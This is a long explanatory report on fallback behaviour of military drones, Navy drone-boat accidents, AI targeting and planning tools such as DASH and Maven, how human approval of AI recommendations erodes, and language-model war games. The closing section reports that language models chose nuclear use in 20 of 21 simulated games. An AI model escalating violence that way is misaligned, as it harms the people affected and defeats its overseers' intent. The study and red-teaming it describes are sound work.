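Engineers have to decide in advance what an uncrewed craft will do when its operators can't reach it or when part of it fails. The American record with this fallback behaviour is mixed. In 2009 a US fighter had to shoot down a US drone that had stopped responding to commands over Afghanistan. In 2025 more than a dozen drone boats automatically switched to idle during a Navy exercise and became a hazard to nearby vessels.

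### How lost-link procedures work

Crews control large drones by radio, usually through a satellite. One link carries commands to the aircraft, and another returns data about its position and condition. These links break often, mostly for a few seconds. *War zones*, a Washington Post investigation of more than 400 major accidents with military drones, reports that a drone that loses its link usually flies in circles until the link returns, and in the worst case goes back to its launch base by itself.

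*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* sets out the steps for the Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance drone:

1. The drone waits 15 seconds in case the link comes back.
2. It flies straight to a holding point that the crew chose before launch, at no more than 2,000 feet above the ground.
3. It circles there for up to an hour.
4. If it still has no link, it stops its engine and comes down by parachute.

A shorter wait would make the drone abandon its mission at every brief interruption, while a longer one would let it fly further on a course that nobody could correct. At 70 knots, it covers about 540 metres in 15 seconds. The hour of circling gives the crew time to repair the link and air traffic controllers time to keep other aircraft away. As a backup, the Shadow can also open its parachute if it leaves its permitted area and the crew cannot intervene.

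Lost-link procedures work best when only the link has failed. In July 2008, a control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predator drones over Afghanistan. When the power returned a few minutes later, two were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared. In 2009, another Predator vanished after a short circuit cut all its electrical power, which disabled the transponder that should have broadcast its location. Troops found the wreckage five weeks later, seven miles from the drone's base.

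The Post found that links had failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents it examined. Some links may have failed because of the accident, since a drone that banks too sharply or drops too quickly can lose its satellite connection on the way down. Even so, crews often lost contact when they most needed it. One Predator pilot told investigators that a crew began to suspect the drone was gone only after three to five minutes of silence.

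### The Reaper over Afghanistan, 2009

On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone should have circled and then, if necessary, returned to base. It flew towards Tajikistan instead, and repeated attempts to regain control failed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* reports that the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield as a last resort. The fighter's missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*.

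An Air Force spokesman refused to speculate about the cause but promised an investigation (Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*). Later press accounts, including one based on leaked Pentagon documents, describe the shootdown but don't explain why the Reaper had kept flying, so it is unclear what the Air Force changed.

Shooting down the Reaper was probably the right decision, since an armed American drone was about to enter another country's airspace. But taking back authority this way depended on a fighter reaching the drone before the border and on the ground below being empty. Over a city, the Air Force would have had to choose between letting the drone continue and dropping several tonnes of wreckage on the people below.

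### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter that weighs about 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. A Navy spokesman told The New York Times that the helicopter should have returned to the airfield immediately and landed, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

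The helicopter flew 23 miles north-northwest instead, into the restricted airspace around Washington. It was then about 40 miles south of the city, according to the programme manager's statement in Grams luftfartsblogg's *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010). The operators switched to another control station, restored the link after about 20 minutes and landed the helicopter safely.

The cause was partly bad timing. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software then abandoned the routine, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The transponder still signaled to air traffic controllers that the aircraft had lost contact, and no other aircraft had to change course.

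Switching off the transmitter and watching what happens would probably have missed this fault, because no late command could arrive. Testers would have to make the link drop in and out and send commands at every point in the routine. The chance of finding the fault depended on the number of lost links, not on the more than 1,000 hours that the Navy noted the Fire Scout had flown since December 2006. If a command arrived at the vulnerable moment in one of every 200 lost links, testers would need about 600 lost links for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

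The Navy suspended flights, restricted how crews could use the helicopter and wrote a software correction, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. It had hoped to fly again in early September, but Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gave a new date of 20 September and said that the flights would move to Yuma, Arizona. A later FlightGlobal report says that flights resumed on 10 October, with the new software and procedures in place, and that testing continued at Patuxent River.

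A boundary rule like the Shadow's would have been a good addition, because the helicopter could have followed it without detecting that it had lost contact.

### The X-47B at sea, 2013

On 10 July 2013, the Navy's experimental X-47B jet made the first landings by an uncrewed aircraft on a carrier, the USS George H.W. Bush. It then abandoned a third attempt four miles from the ship.

Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) reports that the aircraft had three navigation computers that constantly checked one another. When two of them detected that the third had failed, the aircraft broke off the landing by itself, climbed and waited for instructions. The test team then chose to skip the landing and sent it to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than its home base. Many reports wrongly credited the aircraft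 with the diversion as well. The Aviationist (2013), for example, wrote that it had detected a computer fault and diverted to an airfield.

The programme manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, said that the aircraft had followed its "pre-planned logic" and that the operator had then followed the test plan (Sicard, 2013, in *Navy*). The aircraft had authority to avoid an immediate danger, but people still decided where it would land.

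The aircraft abandoned its landing with two of its three computers still working because a majority vote between two computers cannot identify which one is wrong. If each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an approach, independently of the others, at least one will fail in about 3 approaches out of 1,000, but two or more will fail in only about 3 out of a million. An unnecessary abort does little harm as long as the aircraft has fuel and an airfield within reach. In an F-16, by contrast, needless recoveries could lead pilots to switch off their collision avoidance software.

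The calculation fails if all three computers make the same mistake, for instance because they share a software fault or a bad satellite signal.

The team had also practised. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, an account by the Navy's aviation command, reports 16 approaches to the carrier over eight months, including five planned tests of breaking off a landing. The public accounts mention no major redesign afterwards, and a manager at Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, suggested that the failed computer might need only a reboot. The divert required several weeks of coordination between the Navy and NASA before the aircraft flew home on 8 August.

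Engdahl said that "everything went right". This is a fair judgment of the fallback, but the trials were less convincing evidence that the X-47B could land reliably. On 15 July a second X-47B also abandoned its approach, which left the Navy with two landings in four attempts, according to *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts* (Ewing, 2013). Both aircraft that abandoned their approaches landed safely ashore.

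### The drone boat trials of 2025

By 2025 the US Navy was testing small drone boats in groups, including the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) from BlackSea Technologies and the 24-foot Corsair from its rival Saronic. Other firms supplied control software, including L3Harris and Anduril, whose product was called Lattice. Much of this work was for the Pentagon's Replicator programme.

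Three incidents in three months had different causes, as far as anyone has disclosed them:

| Date | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| May | More than a dozen boats running Lattice went idle at sea | Software fault |
| 23 June | A boat running L3Harris software capsized the support boat towing it | Mistaken command from an operator |
| July | A moving BlackSea boat hit a stalled boat, apparently a Saronic Corsair | Software failures and human error |

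In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen went idle. The boats drifted among the other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

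In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of security and safety violations and accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely.

Both statements could be true, since nobody was hurt and the sailors were warning about what might happen next time. The sailors' report is more useful because they had worked with the boats and stated a condition for continuing, which a gate requires. The public accounts do not show who, if anyone, had to answer the sailors before the boats went out again.

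The accident in June was more dangerous. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing GARC drones out of a marina in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of them a command that disabled its safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on.

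In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, a reasonable rule in open water that a boat on a tow rope could not follow. The drone sped away, pulled against the rope and swung from side to side in front of the support boat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned back and drove towards the captain, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between the drone and the captain in the water while a third boat carried out the rescue. The incident lasted about three minutes.

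The captain of the towboat was in the most danger but had no way to control or stop the drone. Someone on the dock, however, could remove its main safeguard by mistake.

A Navy spokesperson confirmed that the boat had received "an inadvertent command" and said that everyone in the trial had stopped work for a safety review (DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The project later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control a mix of craft from different manufacturers.

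In July, a few weeks later, a boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters investigation in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the video as a Corsair and the other as a GARC, which appeared to continue on its course.

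A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved communication failures between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. Such connections are easy to neglect because each company can show that its own product works.

Testing boats one at a time can also miss the problem. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) reports that a prototype for a related class of boat passed tests of its seaworthiness and single-craft autonomy in November 2024. The Navy approved production two months later, while work on software for groups of boats continued. The single-craft tests were a fair basis for letting a boat navigate alone, but they could not show how it would behave beside a stalled boat.

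### The paused contract and the replies

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Pentagon would not explain the pause or discuss the cause of the accidents. It is not publicly known whether L3Harris software was running on either boat in July.

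Pausing a supplier's contract quickly removes a suspect product from a trial. But if the fault lay in the connection between the products, another company's software could fail in the same way. The Defense Innovation Unit could have reduced that risk by publishing at least a short account of the cause.

L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach" between operators and industry.

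Anduril made the fullest defence in a blog post after press reports in November 2025. It wrote that "we do fail … a lot" and argued that this is how development should work (Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). More than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. In one trial of its Altius drone, engineers found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. They paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. Anduril also said that its early drones had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and that it had substantially redesigned one of them in response to feedback from Ukrainian units.

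The company added that large exercises are the right place for faults to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It said engineers had corrected the fault in the boats before testing resumed. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors were behind the criticism.

Anduril is right that a programme without failures is probably testing too gently, but its argument holds only if the failures do not endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. The boats went idle at night among other vessels, and sailors had to clear them away. Anduril's case for frequent testing also does not answer the sailors' complaint that its staff had misguided them.

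Anduril called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its tests, which is hard to assess without the number of failures. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Counts of tests, failures and unplanned risks to people would support Anduril's argument much better than total flying hours.

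### What has happened since

Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, far fewer than the thousands it had promised. Reuters reported that month that the Navy office that buys drone boats was under review and might close. The admiral who led it had already lost the job after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint, but the reports do not connect this to the boat failures.

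The Navy kept buying boats after the setbacks. By June 2026, Saronic had a production contract for the Corsair worth more than $400 million, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). On 8 June, the Navy used a Corsair to rescue two crew members of an Army helicopter that had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz (Walsh, *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool*, 2026). StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2026), a weaker source, reports that three Corsairs attacked a naval maintenance site in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas in early July.

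Manson writes that in 2025 Replicator's leaders were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. In July 2026, the Navy held its first live-fire exercise with the GARC (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Sailors drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned warship, while a second boat filmed the strike (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*). An empty ship is a good target for this stage, but a strike by one boat is weak evidence that 30 boats can now share the same water safely.

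The Navy is now adding larger craft. It ordered 30 medium drone ships in September (Trevithick 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*), and by late October one medium vessel was on its first deployment (Seck 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). Larger ships are harder to tow and do more damage in a collision, so their fallback behaviour matters more.

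### When stopping is safe

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its designers have to plan a route, an altitude and a way to end the flight if a fault occurs. A boat can cut its engine, but stopping is safe only if nothing else is moving nearby and someone can recover the boat.

A boat travelling at 35 knots covers 80 metres in about four and a half seconds, so people busy diagnosing a stalled boat may not be able to warn anyone in time. The moving boats need to detect the stalled boat with their own sensors, since the fault that stopped it may also have stopped it from broadcasting its position. In early trials, halting every boat in the area as soon as one stalls would be safer still, provided they have enough space between them.

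Recovery gets harder as the group grows. If three towboats each need 90 minutes to bring in one drone boat and return, recovering 15 would take seven and a half hours, while the rest drifted. Drones with the same software can all stop for the same reason, so testers should plan for the whole group to fail at once. A good limit for each stage would be the number of drones that crews can recover before dark.

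In war there may be nobody to recover the boat. If it stops near an enemy coast, the enemy may capture it, along with its software and sensors. The Navy might therefore want it to head for open water or sink itself rather than idle, which was the right choice on the test range. Moving from trials to operations can thus require new fallback behaviour, which needs its own tests.

Designers could give a boat different fallbacks for different situations, such as stopping when alone and slowing gradually when in formation. The software would have to detect which situation the boat was in. In June 2025, the software on a boat under tow responded as if the boat were in open water. A hull switch that physically disconnects the engine would be more dependable for towing, as long as the towboat's crew sets it before attaching the rope.

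## AI in command staffs: the DASH experiments and the Maven targeting system

Military staffs increasingly use AI to find targets, match them with weapons and draft plans of attack. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. This result supports letting software draft plans, but only weakly supports carrying them out unchecked. Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, already has a larger role in real operations, although there is much less public evidence about its accuracy.

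### The three experiments of 2025

The Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) test tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each 2025 experiment covered one part of that work. Software teams spent two weeks in Las Vegas building a tool and trying it with battle managers in a simulated battle.

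| Round | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Decide what can and may be done about an object, from attack to rescue | No figures given | Teams with tools decided seven times faster; tools made about as many errors as people |
| July | Choose weapons for a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; about as many errors as people |
| September | Draft a full course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

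In April, US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). But everyone worked unaided first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by giving half the crews the tools first.

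In July, six companies and a team of military programmers built software that read each order and ranked the available weapons, often with reasons. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read them all. In practice the officer would see only the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options.

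Officials and reporters gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The July figures in the table imply a 120-fold gain per batch of options, or 400-fold per option. These calculations presumably use different start and end points. A more useful measure would be the time from an order to a decision that a competent person had checked.

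The September round was the hardest. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft away from a damaged base and protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, among other tasks. A full course of action includes the main attack and supporting forces, such as refuelling aircraft and jammers.

### Plans with subtle errors

After the July experiment, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, warned that the fast machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that called for a weapon with an infrared sensor but didn't account for cloudy weather. An officer who didn't think about the weather could easily approve such a plan, because the weapon might otherwise suit the target.

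Subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct than absurd ones, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better. He still wanted a person to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future".

One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The fault was easy to fix, which is encouraging, but it alone had made at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid. Members of a human staff make more varied mistakes, and their colleagues may catch them.

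### What the 97 percent score means

The best tool's 97 percent score in September is less relevant to Claude's warning than it seems, because the simulation did not fully include weather, the factor in Claude's example. Organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Ohlund acknowledged other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They also imposed time pressure and used unclassified approximations of real weapons data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the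 written briefings into a form its software could use.

The comparison was still realistic in some ways. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and real staffs also face new problems under stress. The people often forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. An air force that expects its staff to be overloaded in a war has good reason to want this help.

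But the Air Force compared the best of several tools with the people's overall result. If some of the best tool's lead was luck, that tool would probably score lower on new problems. The official account also omits the number of plans scored. If the Air Force scored 33 of the tool's plans and one failed, the method used earlier for the Sergeant York puts the upper limit on the tool's failure rate at about 14 percent. With nine failures in 300, the limit would be about 5 percent. Both limits would be higher if many of the plans were for the same problem.

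The account also does not explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. A workable plan, with enough fuel and the right weapons, can still target the wrong building or provoke a response the commander wanted to avoid.

In the Air Force's model, drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software performed all 13 and got each one right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 67 percent of finished plans would be free of errors. Checks between steps could raise that share, but an early mistake could also make later steps worse.

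Ohlund rightly said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The teams had only two weeks to build them, so the tools may have improved a lot since. Even with better software, the Air Force would still need to test whether people catch the remaining errors. It could plant a few plausible but bad plans among the recommendations and count how many the battle managers approve.

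### Later rounds and the move to classified networks

A larger Air Force exercise in late 2025 added personnel from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that they repeatedly ran the same scenario, part of which covered dynamic targeting, or attacking targets that appear too late for the normal planning cycle.

In May 2026, the Air Force connected the three functions from the 2025 rounds. One company's software proposed what to do about a target, another's matched the target with weapons, and a third's drafted the full plan. A government program passed data between them. Using separate tools makes it easier to replace a bad one, but testers need to check how each tool responds to another's mistakes.

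According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said a task that had taken a team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took so little time that they could finish five or six. This is one team's impression after a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and gave only "initial trends".

The participants in May also had to look for weaknesses in the software's reasoning, while its developers sat behind them. This is a good way to find faults, but someone whose job that week is to criticise a tool will probably be more alert than a tired officer who has used it successfully for months.

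A Space Force member led the crew in another round in July 2026. Its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle, a valuable addition because a plan can be lawful when the software starts work and forbidden by the time an officer reads it. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes an officer who says the framework should let the Air Force move a tool to classified networks once an experiment has validated it. These experiments would then be part of the test a tool must pass before that move. The article doesn't report what share of the plans were workable or give a pass mark, and both gaps should be filled before the Air Force moves any tool.

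### Maven's path into operations

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It later became a platform that combines many kinds of data on a digital map. Its software marks possible targets and helps staff rank them, choose weapons and pass on orders. People confirm the targets, and a commander approves each strike.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed much of this method in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. However, this compares an exercise with a war, in which more unexpected things happen.

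This saving in staff also makes rollback harder. A commander who loses confidence in Maven can switch it off, but the 20 people who remain can't do the work of 2,000 by hand. The command would have to attack far fewer targets or keep using software it distrusts. To keep switching Maven off a workable option, the command needs some staff who regularly plan without it.

The exercises led to Maven's use in combat. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that American forces had used its algorithms to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told her that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. Moore also said that in a trial, software that recommended weapons and the order of attacks had often done worse than human planners. In line with these results, Central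 Command gave AI more authority to find targets than to plan attacks.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven also come from Manson's reporting in 2024. Soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then. An average from clear weather would still have been a poor basis for using it in winter, and a correctly identified tank may be a wreck or belong to a friendly force.

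There seems to be no comparable public figure for the 2026 version. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even basic information about the effectiveness and safety of military AI systems is often hidden from Congress and the public. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data to monitor software owned by private companies. The second concern is more serious, because secrecy towards the public may be justified in wartime, but without performance data no officer can judge at a gate whether a system should get more authority.

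### Maven in 2026

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used it. That funding could pay for better testing, but it also makes the system harder to abandon.

By then the United States was at war with Iran. American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets within about a week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and Central Command said AI tools helped it manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when.

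A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Staff could have spent longer on each target, since many people work in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. The pace is more worrying for targets that the software finds during the fighting, because staff have no earlier file to compare them with.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington, where critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate the results. By contrast, Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran and that it is wrong to say people have left the loop. Both views can be correct, because an officer may approve every strike and still lack the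 time to find out whether the software is right. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, would help settle the dispute.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg revealed the change in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedure, a human operator starts each action. The new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

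This is a move from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop, at least for those steps. How much it matters depends on which steps the doctrine includes. If software starts a search of satellite images, the worst result is usually wasted effort. If it sends a drone to watch a house, it takes the drone away from another task and makes that house more likely to become a target. If it assigns an aircraft and a bomb before anyone has looked at the evidence, the officer who reviews the plan has to stop an attack that is already being prepared.

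A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations. Both statements are compatible with the reported change, because software could start almost every step before a strike and still leave the last one to a commander.

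The 2018 edition of the joint doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) is public, but the new edition is not. The closest public evidence of its contents may be the Air Force's own targeting doctrine, released on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), that document incorporates updates from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. The newsletter's short summary does not mention AI. Readers therefore cannot check from public documents which steps AI may start, or what a supervisor must do before the next step.

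Commanders will soon have more such software to choose from. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. It also reports concerns about how to govern these agents. Thunderforge, an earlier project launched in March 2025, combines intelligence with battlefield data to help commanders plan.

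Because these tools are decision aids, they do not need the senior approvals required by Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for the newer technology. Other rules still apply, including the law of war and commanders' rules of engagement, but none sets a test or approval that the software itself must pass.

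### How approval becomes a formality

An officer's approval is a safeguard only if the officer has a real chance of noticing and rejecting a bad recommendation, and speed reduces that chance. The XVIII Airborne Corps once set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work, each would have to make a decision every 72 seconds, even if nobody checked a colleague's work.

More accurate software can even lead to more bad decisions. The number of bad recommendations that a staff approves is:

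bad approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are bad, and *c* is the share of bad ones that the staff catches. As an invented example, suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations a day, 10 percent of them bad, and the staff catches 80 percent of the bad ones and approves the other two. A better tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day, only 3 percent of them bad, but the hurried staff catches just 40 percent of the bad ones and approves the other 18. The share of recommendations that are bad but approved barely changes, from 2 to 1.8 percent, even though the tool's error rate falls by more than two-thirds.

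The way software presents its advice can also weaken the officer's check on it. An officer who sees only a ranked list may compare the first option with the second and never ask whether to attack at all. If the screen shows only the sensor data that led to the software's error, the officer has no independent way to catch it, as Patriot crews found in 2003. An officer may also expect more blame for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice that everyone else accepted.

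Official standards do little to prevent this. According to a comparison by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could reasonably claim to meet either standard with ten minutes per target or with ten seconds. A minimum review time would be crude, but officers could at least tell when they were breaking it. Commands could also limit the number of recommendations per reviewer, so that a faster tool didn't automatically lead to less careful review.

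There are military arguments against such limits. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. If he is right, a slow staff could lose forces while it deliberates. But this is mainly a reason to shorten reviews of urgent threats, such as an incoming missile, and gives little reason to rush a strike on a fixed target such as a building.

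### Experiments on trust in AI advice

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some participants received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

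People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty and the adviser's supposed competence also affected the answers.

If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff worse supervisors by replacing their distrust with too much confidence. One DASH participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, while still describing some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". That is a healthy attitude, but the official account presents growing trust as a success in itself, when it would be one only if people trusted good plans more than bad ones.

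The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study were members of the public who faced no real consequences. Trained officers might be more careful, or might defer more because their superiors had approved the system. Distrust is also a problem in armed forces. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger.

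In a newer study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* (2024), more than 500 people took part in two experiments with simulated drone strikes. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless, and they could then change their decision.

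When the robot disagreed, people in the larger experiment reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants had seen pictures of civilian victims beforehand and had been asked to take the task seriously. The images had passed so quickly that participants were uncertain, and the robot seemed to offer a second opinion.

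Neither experiment used military staff or a real targeting system, so the exact percentages do not apply to Maven. But an armed force could repeat Holbrook's method with its own officers using few resources. In a training exercise, it could replace some of the software's recommendations with random ones and compare how often the officers approved each kind. If they approved the random ones almost as often as the real ones, their commander would have good reason to cut the number of recommendations or require an independent source for each target.

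## War games played by language models, and red teams against military AI

A war game is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and face an opponent's response. Researchers now let language models play, and the results vary widely. In one set of 21 games published in 2026, 20 included the use of nuclear weapons. In another set, the models avoided war until the researchers gave one side an explicit goal. Red teams, which play the adversary against the AI system itself, have exposed serious weaknesses in military AI, but there seems to be no public case of their findings keeping a system out of service.

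### What a war game can test

Armed forces use war games to train officers and to study situations for which there is little real data, such as nuclear crises. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes war games as a way to examine human judgment under uncertainty and competitive pressure. The players' reasons matter as much as their moves, so organisers question the players afterwards.

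A game can also reveal problems that appear only when two sides interact. The DASH experiments' scores for workable plans could not capture such problems. If a planning tool recommends a show of force every time it meets resistance, a few games may expose the pattern.

Games cannot measure how often a system will fail in service. The zero-failure calculation used for the Sergeant York requires independent trials in conditions like those of real use. Game designers choose rare and difficult crises, and nobody knows how often such crises will occur. Testers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, and experts may disagree about whether a threat was reckless or prudent.

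A thousand runs of a war game with one model will all share that model's biases, so repeating the game doesn't remove them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

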